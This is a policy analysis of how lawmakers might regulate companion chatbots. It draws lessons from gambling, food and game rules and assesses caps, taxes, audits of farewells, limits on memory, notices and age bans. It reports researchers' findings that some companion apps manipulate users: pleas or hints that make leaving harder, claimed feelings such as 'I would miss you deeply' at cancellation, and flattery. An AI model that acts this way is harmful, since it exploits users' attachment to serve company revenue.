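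Companies would have to assess this risk before release, although there is no agreed clinical test for emotional dependence. Kirk and colleagues needed a month-long trial with about 2,000 people to estimate how much a warm chatbot adds to the risk. A small company could hardly repeat that for each new version, and its trials would have to involve children, who may react differently at 10 and at 17. The proposal also requires companies to keep monitoring the risk after release, but exempts the smallest companies from this monitoring.

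Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models. Roeingh sees this as a gap, because training can make a chatbot agreeable and humanlike even when no one planned to build a companion. The gap may matter less than it seems, because a company whose training produced a chatbot that fosters dependence would still be breaking the rule on behaviour.

By default, chatbots could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it. Social networks and games could not switch on a built-in companion automatically or display it prominently to minors, and opting out would have to be easy.

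The proposed KIDS Act doesn't go as far as the European Parliament wanted. Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media, with access from 13 if parents agree (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The summary on the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* page mentions an age limit of 15 for opening an account without a parent, but only for social networks and video platforms. Parliament and the member states can still change the text before it becomes law. According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, the act would add to the Digital Services Act, which already requires online platforms to protect minors, and the planned Digital Fairness Act.

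Britain's plans are less detailed. The government intends to require age checks for chatbots designed for sexual role-play and to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on other chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*.

### Federal inaction and state lawsuits

The United States has no federal law on companion chatbots. Senator Jon Husted introduced the CHAT Act in September 2025 to protect minors from sexual and other harmful content (Tech Policy Press, *Breaking Down the CHAT Act*). A later bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4199*, finds that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards and that minors have trouble recognizing advertising built into its replies. In October 2026 ABC News described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI", while President Trump has warned the states not to regulate it themselves.

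In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate and limit the risks that companion chatbots pose to children. Nearly a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

The courts may matter sooner, because New York's law restricts what a chatbot can say, including its opinions about films, and a company could plausibly challenge it as a violation of free speech. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any of these state laws violates free speech.

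States are also suing under older laws. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under state consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. These laws cover nearly anything a company sells, so the states don't have to prove that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot. They can also seek remedies for adults, whom most of the new design rules leave out.

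## Which kinds of rule carry over to companion chatbots

Nobody appears to have evaluated a legal rule for companion chatbots yet, so any verdict on which ones will work is largely an inference from gambling, food and games. The rules that worked on those products tended to meet five conditions:

- The rule limits a dose that someone can measure and that closely tracks harm. A stake limit does, because every pound bet has an expected loss.
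- A regulator can run a test for compliance. A laboratory can find trans fat in a pastry, whereas officials are still arguing over which foods are ultra-processed.
- Makers can offer a less harmful version. British drinks companies replaced sugar with sweeteners and kept their customers.
- Users and companies have few easy ways round the rule. One Norwegian account covers every Multix terminal, but Belgians could reach banned games by changing the country setting of an App Store account.
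- People lose little that they value. Hardly anyone missed trans fat.

The table applies these conditions to the main proposals for chatbots.

| Rule | Measurable dose | Workable test | Safer version | Hard to get round | Little lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on minutes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Cap on spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Tax based on a design score | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
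| Ban on manipulative farewells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Ban on random rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Ban on claimed feelings | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Ban on memory | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Repeated "not human" notices | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Removal for minors | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear |

A rule can be worth having without meeting all five criteria. Norway's ban on slot machines left players without a safer version for a year and a half, yet calls to the gambling helpline fell. But a rule that meets few of the criteria needs stronger evidence of harm.

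### Caps on minutes, messages and money

Losing money at roulette is itself the harm, at least for someone who can't spare it, but time spent with a chatbot may be harmful, useful or neither. A cap on minutes would treat a teenager who spends an hour practising French the same as one who spends it hearing that nobody else understands her.

The evidence linking time spent with chatbots to harm is also thin. In one trial, heavier users of ChatGPT ended up lonelier, but the researchers hadn't assigned how long each person used it, so the extra use may not have caused the loneliness. What happens in a conversation may matter more than how long it lasts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) analyses transcripts of people seeking companionship from AI. Among the transcripts that showed emotional overreliance, distress over the AI's role came up 42 times across only eight transcripts, and distress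 about attachment came up 27 times across only two. A one-hour limit would interrupt many harmless conversations and could miss a harmful one that lasted twenty minutes.

The best argument for a time limit is that it would protect sleep. An hour of chat at 2 a.m. usually takes away an hour of sleep whatever the subject, so a night-time cut-off for children would limit something closer to a real dose of harm. The cut-off would need an exception for children in crisis, and children could easily get round it by opening another app. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, and no central server connects them as one connects Norway's gambling terminals.

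Limiting messages instead of minutes would probably change how people chat more than how much they chat. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people short writing tasks and six chatbots that made them work harder. One chatbot replied in a single sentence, and another showed its reply for only 15 seconds at a time. The researchers dropped a version with long waits because it might have felt like a punishment. All six chatbots made the tasks take longer, and people found ways to adapt. The study tested writing tasks rather than companionship, but its participants adapted much like the roulette players who replaced one £100 bet with two £50 bets and stayed longer.

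A spending cap carries over much better. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined have their own currencies, which obscure how much real money a user has spent. A monthly limit in real money would be simple to define and check, and companies could still sell a flat subscription. It would protect the few people who spend heavily on gifts and outfits for a companion. But someone who pays $10 a month and talks all night would never reach it, so it would prevent only a small part of the harm that worries lawmakers.

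A regulator could in principle cap relationship-seeking behaviour itself, but this could easily go wrong. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at a moderate 0.5 on their relationship-seeking scale, so a cap of 0.5 would still allow the tested setting that produced the most attachment. It would also not affect the typical 2025 model, which sits at about 0.28.

### What a tax would charge for

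A tax on chatbots could be based on time, revenue or design. Suppose a company owed 5 cents for each hour of conversation. A user who chats for an hour a day would cost it $1.50 a month, or 15% of a $10 subscription. The company would have a reason to stop encouraging very heavy use, but it would owe as much for an hour of French practice as for an hour of harmful conversation. An app that sells advertising might respond by showing more ads in each conversation.

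A tax on revenue is easier to collect but gives a company no reason to change its product. Britain's 40% duty on online casino games takes the same share of a pound lost on a fast game as on a slow one. With general assistants, someone would also have to decide how much of a ChatGPT subscription pays for companionship.

The British sugar levy worked because it charged for sugar content, which manufacturers could change. A similar levy on chatbots would need a design score, with no tax below a threshold. If companies owed £1 a month for every user of a chatbot scoring 50 or more out of 100, a company with two million users would save £24 million a year by lowering its score from 55 to 49, so it would certainly try to. Such a score would be hard to establish because chatbots have no equivalent of sugar content, which any laboratory can measure with the same result.

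Researchers have built some possible ingredients. *INTIMA* (2025) is a set of tests that sorts replies into those that reinforce companionship, those that maintain boundaries and those that do neither. Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rank replies by how relationship-seeking they were. A crude score based on *INTIMA*'s categories might be:

score = 100 × reinforcing replies ÷ all replies

A chatbot that reinforces companionship in 60 of 100 replies scores 60. But *INTIMA* counts some off-topic replies as neutral. If the regulator calculated the score from real conversations, the company could lower it to 48 by adding 25 neutral replies, without changing any of the original 60.

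Random variation can also let a chatbot pass a test it should fail. Suppose repeated tests of the same chatbot have a standard deviation of 5 points. A chatbot whose true score is 52 would score below 50 in about one test in three. Given three attempts, it would have a 72% chance of passing at least once.

Even a precise score might reward the wrong thing. *CompanionBench* (2026), another benchmark, tries to separate real support from a show of warmth, and reports that leading models mostly fall short on real support. A warm reply that challenges a bad plan may do more good than a cool one that agrees with it. Until researchers can show that a lower score means less harm to users, a levy based on the score would repeat the mistake of regulating food by its additives.

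### Testing a goodbye

A ban on manipulative farewells comes closer to meeting the five conditions than any other rule specific to chatbots. The safer version already exists, since the wellness app Flourish produced no manipulative farewells. Few users would miss being asked to stay.

The audit by De Freitas and colleagues, in which a simulated user said goodbye, is nearly ready to use as a test. The two people who judged the replies agreed closely, with agreement scores from 0.91 to 1 across the six apps, where 1 is perfect. The researchers could automate new conversations on Chai and Flourish, but on Replika they had to create a separate profile for each one. A law could require companies to give auditors automated access.

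If an auditor says goodbye 200 times and gets no manipulative replies, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. On an app with a million goodbyes a day, that would be 15,000 manipulative replies a day. A regulator would therefore have to set a tolerated rate and choose enough trials to test it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials with no manipulative replies.

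Lawmakers would also have to define the offence carefully. The rule could allow "before you go, your essay is due on Thursday", which is useful, and forbid "before you go, I want to tell you something", which withholds information to get another reply. It would need an exception for danger, because a chatbot shouldn't just wish good night to someone who says goodbye after an evening of talking about suicide.

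Slot games are easier to test than companion chatbots because every player gets the same software. An auditor can run a game a million times and compare the results with the published odds. A companion's replies depend on the character, the user and everything they have said to each other. PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million characters, so 200 conversations can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The company may also update the model the week after the audit. Tests on a new account also don't show how a companion treats someone who has confided in it for a year.

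Longer tests with simulated users would help, as would checking a sample of real conversations with names removed. Software could do some of the checking. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that uses a second language model, normally from another company, to check each exchange for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery and claims to human feelings. A regulator would first have to check such a tool against human judges, and people who confide in a chatbot may not want official software to read their conversations.

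### Random rewards and claimed feelings

A ban on random rewards is easier to enforce because the rewards are usually part of the app's interface. Linky, one of the five apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues, has slot-machine games and lets users spend its currency on random draws of cards. An auditor can find these features in an afternoon, and removing them doesn't make the conversation worse. The law should define a reward as points, items or unlocked features, because a chatbot's ordinary replies are also unpredictable and a broader definition could cover them.

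A ban limited to random rewards would miss some similar practices. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users currency for opening the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it for turning on notifications. A broader ban on rewarding people for coming back would cover both practices. App stores would still need to help enforce it, or it could fail as Belgium's loot box ban did.

Claimed feelings are harder to regulate, although human judges can usually recognize them. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 cases of humanlike design, and 61 of these suggested that a character had emotions, hunger or other inner states. The judges disagreed about five of the 171. They disagreed four times as often about manipulative designs that didn't fit an existing category. At least 67 of the 171 cases were in the interface, where a screenshot can prove them, and 84 were in the model's own words, which vary.

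The evidence of harm is much less exact. Kirk and colleagues varied claimed feelings, shared secrets and signs of care together, so nobody knows which of them made people attached. A complete ban could also cover "I'm sorry to hear that" and most fictional characters. Adults who choose a companion knowing what it is would lose much of what they came for.

A narrower rule would forbid a chatbot to claim feelings about the user's leaving, absence or spending. When Rauh and colleagues told Nomi that they were going to unsubscribe, it answered, "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's character expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. In these cases, the claimed feeling directly serves the company's interest, and an auditor can trigger it by cancelling, staying away for a day or buying something, all of which the researchers did. The rule would not affect the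 pirate captain or the sympathetic listener.

### Memory

In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, a chatbot's memory had almost no effect on attachment and none on mental health, though a longer trial might find more. Memory looks like an obvious target for rules because it makes a chatbot seem to know its user. For now, the evidence doesn't support regulating it as if more memory caused more harm.

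A ban on using information from earlier conversations would also have clear drawbacks. A chatbot would have to ignore earlier signs of a crisis unless the ban included a safety exception, which New York's rule for minors lacks. Users would also have to repeat details such as their allergies, their exam dates and the name of a dead parent.

Regulating how a company uses memory makes more sense. Rules could let a chatbot use earlier conversations for safety and for facts that the user asks it to keep, but not to persuade someone to return or pay. An auditor could test this by mentioning a bereavement in one session, threatening to cancel in the next, and checking whether the chatbot uses the bereavement to persuade them to stay. The auditor could test the safety exception in the same way, by writing about suicide on Monday and sending a vague but worrying message on Tuesday, to which the chatbot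 should respond with more care. For children, switching off other uses of memory by default is a reasonable precaution while researchers run longer trials.

### Strict defaults

Defaults can protect people because people are reluctant to change settings. In Åland, far more new customers set a deposit limit when the company asked them to at registration than when it didn't ask. In Victoria's hotels and clubs, hardly any of the money gambled on machines was played using a YourPlay card. If a companion app starts with notifications off, no night-time messages and a modest spending limit, most users will probably keep at least some of these protections.

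Turning protections on by default can make a large difference even if parents make the same effort either way. If only 20 of 100 parents ever open the settings, protections that are off by default reach at most 20 children, while protections that are on by default reach at least 80, even if all 20 parents switch them off. The figure of 20 is invented, but the argument works for any small number.

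Companies already know that defaults influence users. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined had some defaults that worked against the user, such as notifications switched on or a paid chat model selected when a free one was available. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

A strict default won't last if the company can reward users for loosening it. Melbourne's casino had a similar problem when customers set enormous limits to unlock faster machines. A law could forbid such rewards and delay any loosening until the next day, much as Norsk Tipping makes customers wait to raise a loss limit. Adults would lose little because they could still change any setting, but for the same reason defaults are least likely to help people who badly want to keep going.

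### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

Almost every law on companion chatbots requires a notice that the user is talking to a machine, and some require it repeatedly. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, challenged the repeated notices in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee summarizes in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

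Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine and get attached anyway, whereas lawmakers assume that people get attached because they forget this. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' own accounts, also found that people attributed emotional significance to these conversations despite knowing they were artificial.

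Reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person could even strengthen their attachment to it. Many people confide in a chatbot because a machine won't tease them or gossip about them, so the reminder might encourage them to share more, and confiding tends to create closeness.

Reminders could also hurt. Some users take comfort in a companion but feel sad that it isn't real, and a reminder on a lonely evening may make them sadder. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo said that a person with nobody else might even think of suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message.

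Most of this is a hypothesis. The paper argues from research on attachment and self-disclosure, and doesn't report a trial of reminders. One final message shows that someone had the thought, but not that a reminder would cause it. The argument is strongest against the claim that reminders prevent dependence, which also lacks good evidence.

Reminders cost almost nothing and may help some people. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, accept them on these grounds, though they agree that notices alone can't deal with harmful relationships. Young children may be confused about what is alive, and everyone has a right not to be deceived, whether or not the truth changes how attached they become.

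That right justifies a clear notice at the start and an honest answer whenever a user sincerely asks, but not interrupting a distressed person every three hours. Companies could test the timing and wording of reminders by randomly assigning users to different versions, as Chai did when it tested replies. Until someone runs such a test, a law could let companies postpone a reminder during a crisis.

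Warnings about particular behaviour haven't worked much better. In a two-week trial of the *Safety Nudges* tool, nearly all of the 45 frequent chatbot users said they had become more aware of possible harms, but Elangovan and colleagues found no clear change in their behaviour. Ambrose expects that people will come to click away chatbot notices without reading them, as they do with cookie banners.

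Chile's food labels did better partly because a company could remove one by changing its recipe, and a shopper could choose a product without one. A "not human" notice appears on every chatbot, and no redesign can remove it. A label required only on badly behaved apps would be closer to Chile's, and the farewell audit could be a basis for one.

### Keeping minors out

Barring minors from companion chatbots is attractive mainly because it requires the least knowledge of how chatbots cause harm, but enforcing it requires knowing a lot about who uses them. Ambrose cites a 99.3% success rate for one facial age-estimation service with 13- to 17-year-olds. That figure doesn't show how many adults the service mistakes for children. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 10 million adults, half a million people would have to prove their age another way or lose access. A face scan at registration also doesn't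 stop a teenager from borrowing a parent's account later.

Substitution is likely to be a bigger problem for companion chatbots than it was for Norway's slot machines. A Norwegian who wanted to replace the machine at the grocery shop had to find a bingo hall or a foreign website, while a teenager can replace a companion in a minute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards without their parents' knowledge, and points to the popularity of romantic and sexual role-play apps among teenagers.

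A general assistant may not be a safe alternative to a companion. The advocacy group notes that in October 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's media, gave an "unacceptable risk" rating to ChatGPT for Teens, which had not reliably directed teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. A ban that moves lonely teenagers from companions to assistants would help only if the assistants handled these conversations better than companions do.

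Some teenagers would also lose support. Ambrose cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice, and notes that many Americans live in areas with too few mental-health professionals. The average loss may be small, since adults assigned to use Replika for three weeks were no less lonely than those who played word games. But the loss could still be large for a few people who depend on a companion at a bad time, and De Freitas cites research in which 90% of student users were lonely.

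On balance, the case for removal is strongest for romantic and sexual companions, because few people would argue that a 14-year-old needs one and an auditor can recognize one fairly easily. The case is weakest for any chatbot that might discuss a child's feelings. A government that bars minors from companion apps could close them to new young users first and give existing ones several months' notice. Fraser and colleagues recommend gradual changes and criticize companion companies for making sudden ones.

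### Recall, parental control or a duty of care

Three policy proposals draw different lessons from how other products are regulated. Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls* that the United States should treat companion chatbots more like drugs and cars. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product has working safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. A regulator could order a recall of products already on sale. Bernstein sees a ban for minors as a form of recall, because the company may return with a safer version.

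Bernstein makes a good case for giving regulators the power to recall chatbots. Most car and medical device recalls are voluntary, but companies act partly because a regulator could force them to. A carmaker can now fix some faults with a remote software update, and a chatbot company could do the same. Bernstein would also make companies report harmful effects and hours of use, which they already track for their own purposes. Independent researchers studying China's limits on games had billions of hours of playing records but not the players' ages, so they couldn't tell whether children played less.

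The approval test is the weak point, because nobody knows how to show before launch that a companion won't displace friendships, the way an engineer can show that a car's brakes work. Even the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues measured much simpler effects. A regulator who insisted on proof would in practice ban the product. A software update that repairs a companion may also change a personality that someone loves. Bernstein recognizes that this can cause distress and takes it as a reason to act before more people get attached. A recall power would work best for faults that an auditor can demonstrate, such as manipulative farewells or sexual conversations with children.

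Ambrose would leave most decisions to parents. A parent setting up a child's phone could switch on a "child flag" that identifies the user to apps as underage, so adults wouldn't have to prove their age. Parents could then limit time, rewards or flattery to suit the child. Ambrose opposes legal time limits, warning labels, bans on use by all minors and bans on sycophancy, partly because chatbots differ from one another far more than cigarettes do.

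The objection to time limits is sound, and so is the point that nobody has defined sycophancy well enough for a court. The proposal is weak because it protects only children whose parents act. The flag would at least appear when someone sets up the device, which the Åland trial suggests is a good time to ask, though more than half of the gamblers in that trial declined. Bernstein adds that children routinely get around parental controls and that companies have little reason to stop them. The flag would do more good if it were on by default on devices registered to children.

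Fraser and colleagues sort the existing rules into three kinds: "locks and blocks", which keep out certain users or content; relational measures, which deal with unhealthy bonds; and accountability measures, such as risk assessments and complaints systems. They want all three, plus a general duty of care that would require companies to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. They reason that a company that profits from people's reliance on it has power over them, and that a list of forbidden features won't cover every use of that power.

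The three researchers admire Australia's industry code, which the companies drafted and the regulator can enforce with fines of up to A$49.9 million. The code also obliges platforms that distribute AI models to require their customers to comply. One of the researchers holds an honorary advisory post with the regulator. They also praise OpenAI's practice of switching severely distressed users to a less emotive model, but note that outsiders can't check how well it works.

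An open-ended duty could catch tricks nobody has thought of yet. Ambrose objects that companies wouldn't know what the duty required and might block useful conversations about suicide or sexuality to avoid being sued. Fraser and colleagues admit that companies would press for precise rules, and that Britain's planned duty of care for online platforms became a set of specific duties for this reason.

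British gambling regulation offers some support for both sides. The Gambling Commission could get imitation roulette withdrawn quickly because bookmakers needed its licence, even though the games may have complied with the letter of the law. A duty of care for companion chatbots would take years to enforce if grieving families had to go to court, but much less time if a regulator could remove apps from the app stores. A published list of tests, starting with how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye, would give companies a fair idea of what the duty required.

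## How companies respond to such rules, and what chatbot makers may do

Gambling, food and game companies have responded to strict rules in seven main ways. The table gives an example of each, the form it could take with companion chatbots, and whether it had happened by December 2026.

| Response | Earlier example | Possible chatbot form | Seen by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing to just inside the line | Drinks with 4.9 g of sugar per 100 ml | Replacing pleas to stay with a hook that the law doesn't mention | Not documented |
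| Moving users to a less regulated product | Betfred's cycling game in place of roulette | Keeping relationship features for adult accounts or a separate app | Yes |
| Disputing the definition | Food companies' objections to "ultra-processed" | Calling a companion an assistant or a story game | No clear case |
| Offering a voluntary code | The British games industry's loot box code | Company rules for teenagers | Yes |
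| Delaying through courts and lobbying | Norwegian slot machine owners' lawsuits | Free-speech lawsuits and campaigns for a federal law that overrides state laws | Partly |
| Funding favourable research | The bookmakers' unpublished forecast of shop closures | Company-funded trials of companions | Joint trials, but not clearly favourable ones |
| Warning of illegal sellers | British bookmakers' warnings about illegal websites | Warnings that users will move to foreign apps or private models | Yes, from a think tank |

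### Changing the product

The Oregon and Washington laws cover messages in which a chatbot acts abandoned when a minor leaves. In the farewell experiments, however, the reply that kept people longest hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say. A company could drop the messages that sound abandoned and keep the hint, unless a court decided that broader wording in the law covered it. Both laws take effect in January 2027, so it is too early to see whether companies will try this.

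Companies have already moved relationship features away from children. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, and Meta barred them from its chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). When users in China lost their Doubao characters, ByteDance sent them to its separate companion app. Lawmakers whose only aim is to protect children should be satisfied with these changes if the age checks work.

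Relabelling is harder to identify. Most state laws exempt a game character that talks only about the game, so a company might sell a romantic companion as an interactive story. Character.AI still offers minors tools for making stories, but offering them would be evasion only if they worked much like the old chats.

Companies could also charge users to exceed a time limit. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* reports that Character.AI tightened its limits on free users while adding advertisements, content filters and age checks. The article attributes these changes to both computing costs and regulation, so the limits on free users aren't clearly a response to any law. But the limits give heavy users a reason to pay. In California, where only a parent can lift the default two-hour limit for a minor, a company might try to sell longer chats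 as part of a family subscription.

### Codes, courts and federal law

Around the start of 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure that would have required protections for users under 18, including a ban on advertising aimed at children. Bloomberg Government reports that critics saw it as a way to avoid stricter rules. More than 70 organizations backed a rival model bill that would treat chatbots as products, set standards for liability and let a state's attorney general write safety rules. A company's proposal can be useful even if its motives are selfish, but Britain's experience with voluntary codes is discouraging. In *Gambling Harm* (2026), the House of Lords Liaison Committee judged the partly self-regulatory system for gambling advertising insufficient and recommended a ban.

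Chatbot makers have so far raised free-speech arguments in lawsuits over individual deaths. In a Florida case about a teenager's suicide, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage of the case. Google and Character.AI settled lawsuits with families in January 2026, so no higher court has ruled on the question. New York's law looks the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it forbids opinions and flattery. A ban on reward points or late-night notifications restricts much less speech.

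Companies could also escape strict state laws if Congress replaced them with a milder national one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although parts of the technology industry had supported the ban. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a newer bill, approved by a House committee, that would set a federal standard with notices, mental health safeguards and a break after three hours of uninterrupted use. A standard like this would override New York's ban on flattery and California's two-hour limit if it replaced state laws, but it would change little in either state if it only set a minimum.

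### Do strict rules help illegal sellers?

British bookmakers regularly warn that limits and taxes drive customers to illegal websites. According to PoliticsHome, a study for their trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, estimated that 1.5 million people stake up to £4.3 billion a year illegally, with £2.7 billion of it online and up to £1.6 billion in person. An MP repeated the £4.3 billion figure in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling Advertising Debate* (2026) without saying that it was an upper estimate.

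The industry's estimate for all illegal online gambling sounds larger than it is because it counts stakes, not losses. Customers of licensed online slots lost £773 million in the first quarter of 2026. If the house keeps 5% of stakes, losses at that rate imply stakes of about £62 billion a year, more than twenty times the industry's estimate.

The regulator's figures for the number of users are also lower. In research published in November 2026, 1% of British adults and 4% of online gamblers had used an illegal site in the past year (Halvorsen (2026), in *UKGC*). The industry's estimate of 1.5 million users would be nearly 3% of adults, but it is older and may include in-person gambling. The regulator described illegal use as low and stable across the population (quoted in Fung (2026), in *Illegal Gambling Taskforce*). The regulator's survey may miss some users because many people don't know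 whether a site has a licence.

The regulator has declined to estimate how much money people lose on these sites, and the Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025) explains why. One method multiplies three quantities:

money lost = time on illegal sites × share of that time spent gambling × loss per minute

Regulators can estimate the use of illegal gambling sites from web traffic, but they have to use loss rates from licensed sites. Slot players on licensed sites lost about £14 an hour in March 2025, while casino players in an older dataset lost about £67 an hour. The estimate of total losses depends heavily on which games people play on illegal sites, and the Gambling Commission had asked only 117 users about that. It found no evidence of persistent growth in illegal use, and advised caution about precise estimates from other sources.

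Few people use illegal sites, but those who do are unusually likely to have gambling problems. *UKGC Study* (2026) reports on bank data from people who had repeatedly paid illegal sites. Of these people, 91% also used licensed companies, and 45% scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index. *Gambling Commission* (2026) summarizes other research by the regulator, which found that some users were looking for sites outside GamStop, the scheme that lets people bar themselves from licensed online gambling. A stake limit can't have driven these users away, because they had already asked to be barred. Other users were wary of data checks.

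Campaigners also have estimates that suit their case. Journal of Cyber Policy's *GAMSTOP Users and Underage Players Produce Nearly All Revenue for Illegal Gambling* carries a press release that attributes nearly all illegal gambling revenue to self-excluded and underage gamblers. The release comes from the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, which wants stricter rules, so its figure deserves as much suspicion as the bookmakers'.

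At least one of the warnings was wrong. Commentators claimed that new financial checks on big spenders were sending customers to illegal sites, but Frudd (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission provides post-Pilot update on financial risk assessments* that no such checks were in force yet.

The evidence is mixed on whether higher gambling taxes increase illegal gambling. IBTimes UK's *MPs Press Reeves For Targeted Gambling Tax Raises Despite Industry Pushback* reported that a committee of MPs had cited studies in which higher taxes abroad did not consistently go with more illegal gambling. Racing Post's *Treasury's gamble risks driving players underground* objected that the committee had ignored France and the Netherlands. Focus Gaming News reported that the regulator's policy director expected illegal gambling to grow after Britain's latest tax rise.

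The bookmakers are probably right that strict rules send some people to illegal sites, but wrong about how many. Those who do go face serious danger. Grainne Hurst, head of the Betting and Gaming Council, described a journalist who signed up to an illegal site as "Little Bo Peep, age six" and placed bets (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry*, 2026). That danger is a better argument for pursuing illegal sites than for abandoning limits. Britain is spending £26 million over three years on that work. The regulator reported 7.8 million illegal web addresses to search engines in six months, and the search engines had removed about 3 million by the time Halvorsen wrote.

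### Companions without a company

The counterpart of the illegal casino is an AI model that people can download and run on their own devices. Free programs such as SillyTavern let them give the model a character and a personality. Nobody can impose an age check or a time limit on a private copy, and there are no payments to block.

But unlike an illegal casino, a private companion isn't run by a company that earns more the longer people use it. No company sends notifications or retrains the model to hold the user's attention. The model may still flatter the user or handle a crisis badly. Setting one up also takes some skill and a reasonably powerful device, so it probably appeals more to determined adults than to most 13-year-olds. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of people who do this.

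For teenagers, a foreign app is a more likely substitute. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* warns that children will get around bans by using VPNs or their parents' details. After Britain introduced online age checks, VPN use settled about 40% above its earlier level, according to SBC News (2026). The increase shows how quickly people adopt a tool when they have a reason to, though not how many of the new users were children.

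### Who pays for the research

Betting companies say they gave £170 million for British research, education and treatment before a compulsory levy replaced their donations. Some of the industry's donations went through the charity GambleAware. Forward, Bramley and colleagues report in *Assessing potential brief screening questions for use within different social care‐related contexts* that the regulator chose the research questions.

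*Treatment of harmful gambling* summarizes research finding that industry-funded gambling studies were no more likely than others to confirm or reject their hypotheses. This is reassuring about the honesty of individual studies, but such comparisons can't detect bias in the choice of questions. A company could fund ten sound trials of pop-up messages and none of a stake limit, and policymakers would learn only about the remedy that costs the company least.

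Poor disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest also weakens the comparison. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* examined 78 articles on measures such as messages and limits. The gambling industry directly funded 27% of the articles, another 26% gave too little information to identify the funder, and nearly half had no statement about conflicts of interest.

The evidence from food is more worrying. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues (2013) examined published reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain. Ten of the twelve conclusions in reviews that declared no financial conflict of interest with the food industry linked the drinks to weight gain, while five of the six in reviews that declared one called the evidence insufficient. The sample is very small, and companies may fund researchers who already agree with them. Even so, the two groups of reviewers mostly reached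 opposite conclusions from much the same research.

Industry criticism of research can still be right. Dan Waugh, a gambling consultant, told the Lords committee that an estimate of 80,000 British children with gambling problems was based on 25 respondents, one of whom claimed to have tried nearly every kind of gambling, including a licensed casino, in a single week. The same scrutiny would improve research on chatbots.

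OpenAI's joint trial with MIT linked heavy use to loneliness, a result that a company would be unlikely to pay for. Control over data is a more immediate problem than paid-for findings, because a company can decide which outsiders see its usage records and therefore which questions they can answer.

### The companies' case

Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. If age checks, audits and legal advice cost $2 million a year, an app with a million users pays $2 per user, while one with 100 million pays 2 cents. A strict law could therefore leave the market to the largest companies. Exempting small companies could prevent this, but their products may be just as harmful.

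State laws also differ in ways that affect chatbot design. New York's limits on memory for minors are stricter than California's, so a company must either build two versions or give everyone the stricter one. Zweifel-Keegan adds that a shop's chatbot could meet Washington's definition of a companion if it tries to build brand loyalty. Users can sue in Washington and Oregon, so a company can't rely on a regulator to interpret vague terms sensibly.

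ITIF expects a vague "duty of loyalty", like the one proposed in a North Carolina bill, to make companies restrict useful conversations for fear of being sued. It considers rules on reward systems and clear notices more reasonable. Companies can follow rules like these without ruining the product, and the food cases suggest that many would. Although food and drink makers changed their recipes to save money or comply with the law, their customers still got less sugar and trans fat.

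### Drafting rules that are hard to evade

Britain's £2 stake limit left players much less room to adapt than the earlier £50 rule. A chatbot law can leave companies similarly little room if it forbids any attempt to prolong a conversation after the user says goodbye, except for safety, instead of listing banned tactics such as pleas and guilt trips. China's rule comes close to this.

Lawmakers can also anticipate the most likely replacement, as California did by counting sweeteners as well as sugar in its definition of ultra-processed food. When nobody can predict the replacement, a regulator needs the power to act quickly, as Britain's regulator did against imitation roulette. New York's attorney general can add to the state's list of prohibited features, but writing a regulation takes longer than two days.

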